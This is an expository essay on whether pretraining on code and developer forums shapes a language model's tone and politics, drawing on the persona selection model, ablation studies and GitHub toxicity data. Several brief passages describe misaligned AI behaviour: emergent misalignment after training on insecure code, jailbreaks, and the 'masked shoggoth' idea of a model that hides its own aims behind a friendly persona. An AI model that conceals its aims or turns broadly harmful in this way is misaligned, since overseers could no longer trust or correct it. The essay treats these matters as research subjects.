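# Does Training on Code and Developer Forums Shape a Language Model's Character?

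## How training text could give a model attitudes

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting it across a very large collection of documents. Programmers wrote a good part of that collection, including source code, code comments, commit messages, issue-tracker threads where users report faults, question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, and technology forums such as Hacker News. Here, "developer text" means all of this material, and "developer discussion" means the conversational part.

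Companies include developer text mainly because it makes models better at programming, but it also reflects the manners and opinions of the people who wrote it. Programmers have a reputation for being terse, irreverent, libertarian in politics and attached to the "hacker ethic", a set of values that writers have ascribed to early programmers: free access to information, distrust of authority and judging people by skill. There is little direct evidence on whether models pick up any of this, because most experiments that varied the amount of code in training measured only skill.

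To test the suspicion, a researcher has to find a way to count each trait. Terseness is the easiest. The researcher can count the words in a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts, and how often those replies omit a greeting, thanks, or a softening phrase before a correction. These counts should be kept separate because a three-word answer to a yes-or-no question is not curt, and even a long answer can be.

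Irreverence covers profanity, mockery and rudeness, which a human rater or an automatic classifier can label in each reply. Swearing at a compiler is different from insulting the person who asked, so a useful count records the target of the abuse as well as the words.

Libertarian views would show in a model's answers to policy questions about taxes, business regulation, drug laws or surveillance. A single left-to-right score can't capture these views, because libertarians tend to side with the right on taxes and with the left on drug laws. Hacker ethics would show in stances on access to information, authority and openness, such as whether anyone may copy paywalled research or whether an owner may break a manufacturer's digital lock to repair a tractor. Both outlooks involve distrust of authority, so the informative questions are those on which they differ. Software ownership is one example,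 since many libertarians defend it and the hacker ethic tends to oppose it.

In every case the thing to measure is a disposition, meaning a tendency that holds across many prompts, rather than a single rude reply.

### From documents to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, the stage that uses by far the most text. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. This repeats for hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

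Learning to predict text might also give a model attitudes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting the next post in a web forum requires a model of the people posting, including their goals, writing styles and personalities. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Suppose a newcomer files a vague bug report on a site where maintainers usually reply "Duplicate, closing". A model that predicts a warm thank-you will usually be wrong, and training will correct its errors about tone just as it corrects errors about syntax.

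A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, continues the document it is given. Marks and colleagues give an example using Claude Opus 4.6, a finished assistant that behaved much like a base model when they withheld the formatting that marks a conversation. They typed "Please write me a poem about cats", and the model closed the quotation mark and went on to write the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format that mixes code and notes, including the Python version number. The example has no bearing on attitudes, but it does show how readily a model can continue a sentence unrelated to programming with developer text.

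An easy way to get an assistant out of a base model is to write the start of a suitable document. Marks and colleagues describe how, in 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question and let the model continue the pattern. Post-training changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts with the desired answers. In preference training, it trains on pairs of answers, one of which a rater has marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

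Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, says that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically. So later training pushes against any curtness that a model picks up from an issue tracker.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose a theory of how pretraining and post-training fit together. They present it as an existing idea, put forward by several writers since 2022, and they give it a name and review the evidence. They use "persona" to mean a character that the model has learned from text to simulate. It may be a real person, a fictional one, or an AI system.

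The formal version of *the persona selection model* starts from a probability distribution over personas, which a language model learns in pretraining. This distribution includes many hypotheses about the character labeled "Assistant" in a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training provides evidence about that character, because training the model to give answer y to prompt x adds weight to the hypotheses under which the Assistant would say y and reduces the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the current conversation continues to influence which version of the Assistant appears. One can predict what the system will do by asking what that character would do.

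The theory's three authors do not apply it to tone. If it extends to tone, a training answer that opens with thanks counts against the hypothesis that the Assistant is a gruff forum regular, and one that is only a block of code might count slightly in favour.

Much of the support for this account comes from models that generalised their training in unexpected ways. Betley and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues discuss, trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, saying that the United States had 38 states. Emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code leads to broadly bad behaviour, fits the same account, in that the model has learned what sort of character would write such code.

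Lu and colleagues found further support in models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. One direction in these activations separates assistant-like characters from others. They found the same direction in the base models, where it seemed to correspond to helpful, professional human types. Marks and colleagues caution that representations that survive from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers are finding reuse because their tools detect it more easily than they detect new representations.

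The bird-name and insecure-code experiments changed the training after pretraining but not the pretraining corpus. They support the claim that later training shifts a model's character according to patterns learned in pretraining. But none of this evidence is about programmers' manners, and it doesn't show how much any one source of text contributed to those patterns.

The paper also presents its theory tentatively. It does not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character, that the model always stays in character, or that the model never learns anything new in post-training. The largest doubt is whether the theory fully explains the model's behavior. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth", a popular image of an alien creature behind a friendly mask. In this view, the underlying model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only when that suits them. At the other extreme, the model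 is like an operating system, a neutral engine that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no aims of its own. An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a "router", a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to show.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the purest operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the user's side of a conversation in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a request to help poison a city's water, and the model had to supply the result. It wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, and the pattern held across many variants. The base model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each result about 50% of the time. The Assistant's preferences had shaped text that was not in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues mention "persona leakage" as a possible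 explanation, meaning that one character's traits become more likely to appear in everything the model writes. If traits can leak this way, a developer persona's curtness could also spread to text written in other voices.

Anthropic's short version also raises the possibility that longer post-training might make future models less persona-like. Marks and colleagues saw no such weakening during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, though this is an impression, not a measurement. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* goes further, arguing that persona theory is probably incomplete for present systems as well as future ones. Even a sympathetic piece, *a case for model persona research*, accepts that enough optimisation pressure might teach a model certain tendencies regardless of its persona. This last worry seems remote for everyday manner, because it concerns tendencies that help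 with nearly any goal, unlike rudeness.

### The mixture formula

A short formula makes the theory precise enough to calculate with. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, write a model's answer to a prompt as a weighted average over personas, an idea they take from earlier work by Wolf and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues. *SoK* (2023) applies the same device to writing style, with one style per author and a weight for how prevalent each style is in the model's output. For tone, it reads:

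P(tone | context) = sum over personas of P(tone | persona) × P(persona | context)

The chance of a curt reply is the sum, over all the characters, of the chance that a character is speaking times the chance that this character would be curt. *R$^2$A* (2026) connects a formula of this kind to the persona selection model, with one factor for selecting a persona and one for acting it out, and stresses that the split describes behaviour. A network need not contain two separate modules for them.

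Suppose, using invented numbers, that developer text makes up 20% of a corpus and is curt 30% of the time, while all other text is curt 5% of the time. The corpus as a whole is then 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 10% curt. But a model responds to a prompt, which contains clues about who is likely to be writing. If a cooking question implies a 1% chance that the author is a developer, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5%. If a bug report implies a 95% chance, the formula gives about 29%. The same model would be curt about five and a half times as often with the bug report as with the cooking question.

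What happens when the company doubles the developer share to 40%? By Bayes' rule, a persona's weight given a prompt depends on how common the persona was to begin with and on how strongly the prompt points to it. At the 20% share, the odds on a developer author before any clue are 1 to 4. The bug report moved them to 19 to 1, a factor of 76. Keep that factor, start from the new odds of 2 to 3, and the developer's weight rises only from 95% to 98%. Repeating the sum for the other prompts gives these figures:

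| Prompt | Developer weight, 20% share | Curt replies | Developer weight, 40% share | Curt replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery question | 1% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| No clue to the author | 20% | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| Bug report | 95% | 28.8% | 98% | 29.5% |

Doubling the amount of developer text hardly changes the replies to prompts about soup or bugs. Nearly all the change is in replies to prompts that give no clue about who wrote them. An experimenter who tests only prompts that are obviously about coding or obviously not could therefore miss a real effect.

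The formula makes tone depend on the persona alone, a simplification of Choi and Li's general version, which lets the answer depend on the prompt as well. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and they note that the same person may write formally at work and casually with friends. A programmer who is brusque in an issue tracker may be friendly elsewhere. A curt reply to a bug report might therefore reflect the conventions of bug reports rather than the writer's character, and we cannot tell which from the curtness alone.

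The invented numbers can also illustrate what post-training might do. Suppose the Assistant starts with the corpus weight of 20% on the developer hypothesis, and the company trains it on ten courteous answers, far fewer than real post-training uses. A courteous answer has a 70% chance under the developer hypothesis and a 95% chance under the alternative. Ten of them multiply the odds on the developer hypothesis by (0.70/0.95)^10, or about 0.05, so its weight drops to about 1% and the chance of a curt reply falls from 10% to just over 5%.

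Marks and colleagues think the strict view of fine-tuning as updating on evidence is somewhat too strong, partly because post-trained models contain a few internal features that their base models lack. Reweighting these two characters also can't bring curtness below 5%, whereas developers can refine the Assistant until it is more polite than anybody in the corpus.

### Ablations and probes

Researchers test whether a kind of text changes a model by running a data ablation, in which they train models with and without that text, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. Comparing two commercial models can't isolate the text's effect, because the models differ in many other ways.

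An experiment by Minder and colleagues is a good example, though it used a different kind of text. It tested whether values put into pretraining survive in the finished assistant, and whether timing matters. Another language model wrote short first-person reflections, guided by a written list of principles, and the team added them to about 10% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, some only in its last phase, some at both points and some never. The early-only and late-only models were trained on exactly the same tokens in a different order, and every model received the same post-training.

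The models' values depended on when the reflections appeared in training. On moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, the models trained on reflections early ranked truthfulness and justice highest. All the others, including those trained on them only late, ranked learning and creativity highest. Early exposure also led to fewer risky choices than late exposure, by about 4 percentage points in a smaller version of the experiment and 19 in the larger one. But for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, late exposure alone worked at least as well as early exposure alone.

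This result is the clearest reason to think that pretraining text can affect an assistant's character even when post-training is identical. The reflections added only about half a percent to the training tokens, far less than the developer text in a typical corpus. However, each reflection followed a special marker that later introduced the assistant's own replies, so the training deliberately tied their values to the assistant. The benefits also shrank when the post-training answers did not match the persona. Ordinary developer text has no such marker, so any influence it has on the assistant is less direct, and the result does not show how large that influence is.

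An ablation that studies attitudes needs a persona probe, which is a test of a model's traits or views. The simplest kind is a questionnaire. Choi and Li used a public set of 99 traits, each with 1,000 statements, half fitting the trait and half opposing it, and asked models whether each statement was something they would say. With a plain question, the chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave answers that fitted the trait 65.5% of the time. Telling it to assume the named persona lowered the figure to 53.9%, while showing it three well-chosen sample statements raised it to 88.1%. Vicuna, a related model, scored 50.1% on the plain question, about what random guessing would give. If the wording of a questionnaire can move a score by more than thirty points, a three-point shift after adding code means little unless the models being compared get the same wording and the shift recurs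 under other wordings.

A second kind of probe scores what a model writes freely. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a model's expression of a persona as an expected score, estimated by sampling many replies to a prompt, rating each one for the trait, and averaging the ratings. The score may be low under the ordinary assistant prompt and high once someone asks for the trait. This distinction is essential for studying developer manners, because almost any capable model can imitate a rude maintainer on request, and it is the unrequested rudeness that needs explaining. Researchers can also read traits from a model's activations, using directions known as persona vectors.

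### Four rival predictions

Suppose a team trains one model with a large share of developer text and another with little, then gives both the same post-training. There are four broad expectations about what the team would find. The list below uses curtness as the example, but the same expectations apply to the other traits.

| Prediction | Base model, cookery prompt | Base model, bug report | Finished assistant |
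|---|---|---|---|
| Code data changes skill only | No change | No change | No change |
| It shifts tone everywhere | Curter | Curter | Curter on all topics |
| It shifts tone only in developer contexts | Little or no change | Curter | Curter on coding topics |
| Post-training decides the outcome | Any result | Any result | No change |

The argument that code teaches a model only skill is that most lines of a program contain no greetings or insults, so a model could learn a great deal from them without learning manners. This argument is much weaker for developer discussion, which is one reason to test the two separately. The mixture formula favours a shift in tone confined to developer contexts, at least in a model that uses its context well. A shift in tone everywhere would require some form of leakage or many prompts that give no clue to their author. In the extreme case, a model that uses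 its context well could already be as curt about bugs as developers are, and more developer text would then change almost nothing.

Post-training is perhaps the most natural explanation of a model's character for anyone who has watched companies adjust their products, but it isn't the only influence. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, assistants that went through identical post-training still came out with different values. Lambert, in *Lecture 13* of a course on post-training, treats personality as something developers craft. He recalls that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested the loss of the old personality so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within about a day. The episode shows that people notice such differences, but not what causes them, since a new model's pretraining can also differ from its predecessor's.

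The predictions can also be true of different traits. Post-training might determine how courteous a model is, which raters see in every answer, but not change its view of software patents, which rarely comes up. If a study of finished assistants finds no difference in tone, either the developer text had no effect or post-training removed that effect. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing the base models as well.

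## What code repositories and developer forums contain

Real corpora contain less developer discussion than the hypothetical 20% in the worked example, and filters have removed some of the rudest and shortest exchanges. The companies behind the best-known models rarely publish what they train on, so the figures below come from open corpora.

### Shares of code and discussion

The Pile (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) is an English corpus of 825 gibibytes that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources. Programmers wrote most of the text in four of them. GitHub repositories supply 7.59% of the corpus, Stack Exchange 5.13%, chat logs from support channels for the Ubuntu operating system 0.88%, and Hacker News comment threads 0.62%. The three discussion sources together make up about 6.6%, nearly as much as the code. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites that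 also covers gardening and Buddhism, but most of its text comes from its programming site, Stack Overflow. The team included Hacker News for its debate and the chat logs for their spontaneous conversation.

Corpora for programming models have a different balance. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li et al., 2024) describes a corpus of 913 billion unique tokens, collected for the largest StarCoder2 model. Source code accounts for 775 billion of these, or 85%. Pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other contributors review, add 19.5 billion, GitHub issues 11.1 billion and Stack Overflow 10.3 billion. These three sources make up about 4.5% of the corpus, but the share of conversation is lower because pull requests include the code under review. The files counted as source code also contain a good deal of prose. Markdown, the format of most project introductions and documentation,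 takes up 244 of their 1,923 gigabytes, more than any programming language.

Dolma 3 Mix is a current general-purpose corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, on which the Allen Institute for AI pretrained the models in *Olmo 3* (2025). *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses the corpus, lists six sources: web pages (76.07%), scientific PDFs (13.57%), code (6.89%), and small amounts of mathematics, research papers and Wikipedia. The list has no separate entry for forums, chat logs or issue trackers.

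| Corpus | Code | Developer discussion listed as a source |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (share of bytes) | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| StarCoder2, largest model (share of tokens) | 84.9% | 4.5%, including code under review |
| Dolma 3 Mix (share of tokens) | 6.9% | None |

Dolma 3 Mix has nearly the same proportion of code as the Pile, but any developer discussion in it must come from the other sources, mainly web pages. It surely contains some, since forums are public websites, but the published breakdown doesn't show how much. A researcher who removed the code from Dolma 3 Mix and retrained the model would therefore be testing the effect of programs but not of forum threads, which would still be in the data.

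Older models varied even more. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), Google's PaLM and Meta's first LLaMA had similar shares of code in their training data (5% and 4.5%) but very different shares of dialogue (50% and 2%). The dialogue category covers all kinds of forums and social media, so most of PaLM's dialogue was probably not about software.

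### What filtering removes

Corpus builders usually start by choosing popular projects. Gao and colleagues took only GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, the site's equivalent of a bookmark or a like. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the earlier OLMo 2 corpus set a much lower minimum of two stars for its code.

Discussion goes through heavier filtering. Lozhkov and colleagues dropped issues with messages under 200 characters and removed comments from bots. They discarded pull requests that maintainers had neither approved nor merged. In the remaining pull requests, they deleted ordinary comments of fewer than 20 characters. This rule would remove both "Duplicate, closing" and "Thanks, merged!", so its net effect on tone is hard to guess, but it does remove a lot of the extreme brevity for which maintainers are known.

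They also replaced usernames with a counter, so the second person to post in any thread became "username_1". A model can learn from these threads how maintainers generally talk, but it has little to connect one irritable maintainer's comments in different threads into a single persona.

Gao and colleagues kept at most three answers per Stack Exchange question, each with at least three upvotes, and discarded the scores. Lozhkov and colleagues dropped Stack Overflow questions with fewer than three answers but included each answer's score in the text, so their models could learn what kind of answer programmers vote for. To remove mismatched questions and answers, they had a chat version of Llama 2 rate 20,000 examples and trained a classifier on the ratings, so an AI assistant's judgement helped determine which answers stayed in the training data.

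Some corpora also go through a toxicity filter. Longpre and colleagues tested such filters by pretraining 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. Removing documents that scored as toxic on Perspective API, an automatic classifier trained on online comments, made the models produce less toxic text. Filtering for "quality", meaning resemblance to sources such as books and Wikipedia, made them produce more. But toxicity filters are poorly suited to removing programmers' rudeness, and could take out most of a corpus's swearing while leaving the condescension in. *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications* (Ehsani, Rezapour and Chatterjee, 2024) explains that toxicity among open-source developers often takes the form of entitlement, arrogance or condescension, which general-purpose detectors miss. One of its examples of a remark that language models misjudge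 ends "You have nobody to blame but yourself".

### The house style of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is the clearest example of a community with written rules for terseness. For most of the site's history, newcomers read in its introductory tour that it was a place for answers, with no chit-chat. The help pages included a request not to sign posts, because a card with the author's name already appears under each one. Users debated greetings and thanks on the site's discussion board and settled on removing them as noise, and the software deletes some opening greetings automatically. The comment box contained a note discouraging "thanks" and suggesting an upvote instead.

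Other users enforce these habits. Upvotes raise an author's reputation score and downvotes lower it. Users with high scores can edit other people's questions to cut the pleasantries, and can vote to close questions as duplicate, unclear, a matter of opinion or unrelated to programming. A closed question accepts no new answers. The site later deletes many closed questions that attract no interest, and deleted posts do not appear in the public data that corpus builders download.

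A model trained on this text will see many replies that open with the solution. Stack Overflow's reputation for hostility, however, comes largely from downvotes, closed questions and remarks in the comments. The company acknowledged in a 2018 blog post that many people, especially newer programmers, women and people of colour, found the site unwelcoming. But Gao and colleagues kept only questions and answers, and the format that Lozhkov and colleagues describe also excludes comments. Most of the hostility is therefore missing from both corpora, although a web crawl may pick up the full page.

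### How rude GitHub is

GitHub conversations are rarely openly abusive. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, examined 124,757 issue and pull-request conversations in 340 repositories from January 2024 to January 2025. They counted a conversation as toxic if it contained language, such as insults, mockery or dismissiveness, that could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome. Harsh criticism of code could be counted as non-toxic if it stayed professional. A small language model labelled every conversation, a second program flagged 1,874 that the model had probably mislabelled, and two of the researchers checked those by hand. The final count was 946 toxic conversations, or 0.76%.

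The labels seem reliable, at least by the researchers' own standard, because a check of 5,000 conversations that the second program had not picked out found only 11 errors. The sample is not very representative, because every repository had at least 1,000 stars and either a code of conduct or a locked conversation, which suggests that somebody moderated it. Smaller or unmoderated projects might be worse.

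Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, obtained a similar-looking figure from a larger sample. They ran an automatic detector over 101.5 million pull-request comments from 2,828 projects, and it flagged about 0.74% as toxic. But this is a share of comments, while the figure from Rahman and colleagues is a share of whole conversations, and a conversation has several chances to contain a toxic comment. On a like-for-like comparison the two studies are far apart:

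| Pull requests with toxic language | Accepted | Rejected or not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sarker and colleagues | 2.47% | 3.26% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 0.23% | 1.19% |

Different projects and years may explain part of the gap, and so may the definition of toxicity. Sarker and colleagues read 532 comments that they had confirmed as toxic and found that profanity was the most common form, appearing in 58%. Trolling appeared in 18% and insults in 17%. In 13%, the writers criticized their own work, as in a promise to fix "my shitty code", and 9% attacked software or some other object. A comment could belong to several categories. Much of what their detector flags is therefore swearing, some of which isn't aimed at anyone in the conversation. A model that learned to swear like this would be irreverent but not necessarily unkind.

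The same study found that, with its other project characteristics held equal, gaming projects had about seven times the odds (an odds ratio of 7.26) of falling into the high-toxicity group, where at least 1% of comments are toxic, rather than the low one. This is the source of the claim that gaming projects are seven times as toxic as others, but it doesn't mean they have seven times as many toxic comments. Corporate sponsorship cut the odds roughly in half. The researchers also note that many gaming projects do not consider profanity offensive.

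The Linux kernel's mailing list has a worse reputation for harshness than GitHub. Ferreira and colleagues studied its discussions of rejected patches in 2021. According to a summary by Sarker and colleagues, frustration, name-calling and impatience were the most common kinds of incivility, and inappropriate feedback from maintainers was among the leading causes. Because the study covered only rejected patches on an unusually harsh list, its results can't be used to estimate how often programmers in general are uncivil. The list is not a named source in any of the three corpora above.

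Toxicity is associated with rejection on GitHub too. Of the 223 toxic pull requests that Rahman and colleagues found, only 57 were successful. A corpus builder who discards unmerged pull requests, as Lozhkov and colleagues mostly did, would lose about three-quarters of the toxic ones. If the toxicity rates for issues and accepted pull requests hold for the StarCoder2 data, and toxic threads are of average length, those threads contain about 140 million tokens, or 0.015% of the corpus, and most of that text would be civil comments or code.

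That is a tiny share, but who writes the toxic comments may matter more than how many there are. Rahman and colleagues looked at the 16 people who had each taken part in at least ten toxic conversations. Fifteen were project administrators, and all fifteen had both written toxic comments and tried to moderate other people's. One dismissed a user's concerns by asking, "Have you ever written a parser of anything in your life?" These 16 people appeared in a quarter of all the toxic threads. Very active people naturally turn up in more threads of every kind, and outsiders wrote most of the comments in toxic conversations. Still, if a model learned from these threads how experts answer strangers, some of its worst examples would come from experts themselves.

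The median conversation in the 2026 study had only three comments and 41 words, but none of these studies measured ordinary curtness, such as missing greetings or blunt corrections.

*Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub* (van Mil, Rastogi and Zaidman, 2021) tested three tools that estimate personality from text, comparing their results with questionnaires that 267 developers had filled in. The average error was 41%, partly because such tools were trained on other kinds of writing, such as essays and tweets. In GitHub's formatting, for example, an exclamation mark is part of the code for inserting an image, but a tool may count it as a sign of neuroticism. A researcher could make the same mistake by applying a text-based personality test to the output of a model that has learned to write like GitHub.

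### The hacker ethic

The values in the stereotype have a clearer source than the manners. The journalist Steven Levy listed them in *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984), a history that begins with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1950s. "Hacker" then meant an inventive programmer, not a criminal. Levy wrote that the students agreed on their principles silently and issued no manifesto, so he drew the list from how they behaved.

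The hacker ethic has six principles. It holds that access to computers, and to anything that might teach people how the world works, should be unlimited, and that all information should be free. People should mistrust authority and promote decentralisation. They should judge hackers by their hacking and ignore degrees, age, race and position. The last two principles are that people can create art and beauty on a computer, and that computers can improve people's lives.

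The MIT hackers acted on these principles. They left their programs in a drawer for anyone to use or improve, and some picked locks to reach tools they needed. They accepted a twelve-year-old who could program well and had little patience for graduate students who could not. In today's developer text, the nearest equivalents would be arguments for open-source licences, complaints about locked devices and paywalls, and a habit of asking to see someone's code before hearing their credentials.

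Programmers have never all shared this ethic. In 1976 Bill Gates published an open letter accusing computer hobbyists of stealing his company's software by copying it, and Levy describes this as a conflict within the culture. Richard Stallman, whom Levy called the last of the true hackers, took the opposite side and founded the free software movement. Many of its projects use "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms.

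Lozhkov and colleagues kept code with permissive licences or none, and excluded code under copyleft licences, partly because they were unsure how its authors felt about training. This left out much of the software most closely tied to Stallman's version of the ethic. Gao and colleagues selected repositories by stars and describe no such exclusion. The code in the Pile may therefore contain more of this tradition than the code in the StarCoder2 data, although essays and arguments about free software would reach models trained on either dataset through other sources.

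### Programmers' politics

The libertarian part of the stereotype has a historical basis. In the 1990s the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and activists, promoted encryption as a defence against the state. John Perry Barlow's *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) told governments they had no sovereignty online. The *Jargon File*, a long-running glossary of hacker slang, describes a strong libertarian contingent among hackers but says the only safe generalisation is that they tend to be anti-authoritarian.

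The best survey evidence is about company founders. In a 2019 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra compared several hundred American technology entrepreneurs with campaign donors and the general public. The entrepreneurs favoured redistribution, including higher taxes on the rich and government programmes for the poor. They were also socially liberal and supported trade and immigration, but they were conservative on regulation, especially of the labour market. The researchers found this combination rare among other wealthy Americans.

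The libertarian stereotype fits founders on regulation and personal freedom but is badly wrong on taxes and spending. The typical founder in the survey opposed regulation but was willing to pay taxes that a libertarian would oppose. A model that had absorbed founders' views might therefore give libertarian answers about gig workers and social-democratic answers about health insurance.

The survey of founders is weak evidence about the people who wrote the text, though. Founders employ workers, which gives them a particular interest in labour rules, and the survey predates the 2024 election, when several prominent founders backed Donald Trump. Employees of the large American technology companies have given most of their campaign donations to Democrats. Contributors to GitHub and Stack Overflow live all over the world, many of them in countries where "libertarian" is barely recognised as a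 political position. Contributors are also unlikely to reveal much of their politics in issue threads, since people reporting a bug rarely mention their views on subjects such as taxation. Hacker News is more likely to contain its users' political views, since they discuss business, surveillance and law as well as software, but it made up well under 1% of the Pile.

### How newer text differs

All the evidence so far describes text that people mostly wrote themselves. The Pile's Hacker News and Ubuntu logs end in September 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. StarCoder2's code and Stack Overflow data date from September 2023. Dolma 3 Mix is newer, but its code comes from Stack-Edu, a selection of educational files from The Stack v2. Much of that code therefore comes from the same 2023 snapshot.

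In a 2025 study, Daniotti and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the new Python functions that American contributors put on GitHub by the end of 2024. The estimate doesn't cover issue comments, but someone who lets an assistant write a function can as easily let it write the commit message or the reply to a reviewer. The bot filters in the StarCoder2 data looked for keywords in usernames, so they would not remove AI-written text that a person posted under their own account.

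Users asked around 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow at its peak in 2014 and fewer than 5,000 in December 2025, according to counts from the site's public query tool. Many such questions now go to AI assistants in private conversations, which web crawlers cannot reach. A new corpus can still include the old answers, which remain online, but they describe ageing software, and users are adding few new posts in the same clipped style.

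Recent developer text is probably politer and wordier than older text, because AI assistants now write some of it and companies train them to be courteous and to explain themselves. No one appears to have measured this in a training corpus. If it is true, adding recent GitHub text to a new model's training data could make the model sound more like an existing assistant and less like a maintainer. An experiment on developers' manners would then have to record both the date and the source of its text.

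## What changes when code is added to or removed from pretraining

Several teams have pretrained models with different amounts of code, and nearly all measured skill. A moderate share of code tends to help small models reason, while a very large share reduces their general knowledge. Only one of the controlled experiments measured anything close to tone. It measured how often a model writes toxic text, and removing code hardly changed the result.

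### Reasoning, knowledge and judged quality

The largest set of experiments comes from Cohere, which sells language models. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained 64 models with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. They took their text from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and Wikipedia, and removed its GitHub and Stack Exchange portions. They took their code mostly from The Stack, a collection of permissively licensed GitHub files.

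In the main comparison, one small model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Another trained on the same number of tokens, about 30% of them code. The second model spent the first half of its training on an even mix of code and text, and the second half on a mix with 10% code.

| Average benchmark score | Text only | With code | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 49.0 | 53.0 | +8.2% |
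| World knowledge | 9.5 | 9.9 | +4.2% |
| Programming | 0.4 | 4.8 | 12 times as high |

Reasoning improved by four points, but knowledge improved by less than half a point on a very low score. In a separate series of six models, with code shares from zero to 100%, reasoning was best at 25% code, 3.4% above the model with none. It stayed fairly steady up to about 75% code and then dropped sharply. Knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

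Much of the advantage in the table also disappeared later in training. Companies often end pretraining with a "cooldown", a short phase with a larger share of high-quality data. Aryabumi and colleagues gave the same cooldown of 40 billion tokens, a fifth of them code, to the text-only model and to the model that had already trained on 120 billion tokens of code. The text-only model then scored 54.1 on reasoning against the other's 54.9, and 11.1 on knowledge against 10.9. A difference in manners might also shrink during the cooldown, so anyone testing for one should test both before and after it.

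The study's third headline figure, a 6.6% gain in answer quality, is the easiest to mistake for evidence about attitude. The team had pairs of models answer 200 open-ended prompts unrelated to programming, and another Cohere model, Command-R+, picked the better answer in each pair. The 6.6% is the win rate of a model trained with code against the text-only model, minus its loss rate.

The team's instructions told the judge to look for correct reasoning, an answer to the request, factual accuracy and fluent grammar, but didn't mention courtesy. An answer that opened by mocking the question could therefore have won if it was right and the alternative was wrong. The judge may still have favoured friendly answers, as human readers do, but it gave only one overall preference, so the effect of tone can't be separated from that of accuracy.

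Two hundred prompts is also a small sample. After cooldown, the best model trained with code won 37.7% of its comparisons with the text-only model, lost 33.7%, and tied the rest. If each prompt counts once, the standard error of that difference is about six percentage points, so this four-point gap and the 6.6-point one could both be due to chance.

Aryabumi and colleagues also tested a variant that included developer discussion. They replaced 15% of the data in their code-only recipe with equal parts GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and Jupyter notebooks. (In another passage they describe the GitHub portion as commits.) Reasoning improved by 6.3% and programming fell by 9.4%. The team scored only these two abilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on programmers' conversations changes how a model talks. They note that they did not study effects on safety or bias.

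### Keeping the amount of English constant

When a team adds code to a corpus of fixed size, it has to take something else out. Suppose it replaces a fifth of its web text with code and the model's replies become blunter. The model may have picked up programmers' habits, or it may have seen fewer friendly web pages. The team could keep all the web text and add the code, but then the model trains for longer, which might also change its behaviour.

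Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tried both designs. They pretrained models of 374 million parameters on mixtures of web text and GitHub code, and repeated each run with five random seeds. In what they call the competitive setting, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, and the share of code ranged from zero to 90%. In the additive setting, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of web text, plus enough code to make up a share *m* of the total:

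total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − *m*)

At the highest share, 50%, the total is 264 billion. To check the effect of longer training, the team also trained models on the same totals of web text alone.

The next table shows what happened in the additive setting. The percentages come from the straight lines that Petty and colleagues fitted to their results.

| Task | No code | Half code |
|---|---|---|
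| Turning unfamiliar sentence structures into logical notation | 16% | 24% |
| Five-digit arithmetic, multiple choice | 19% | 39% |
| Turning active sentences into passive ones | 78% | 64% |
| Finding the meaning that related words share | 35% | 32% |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 24% | 19% |

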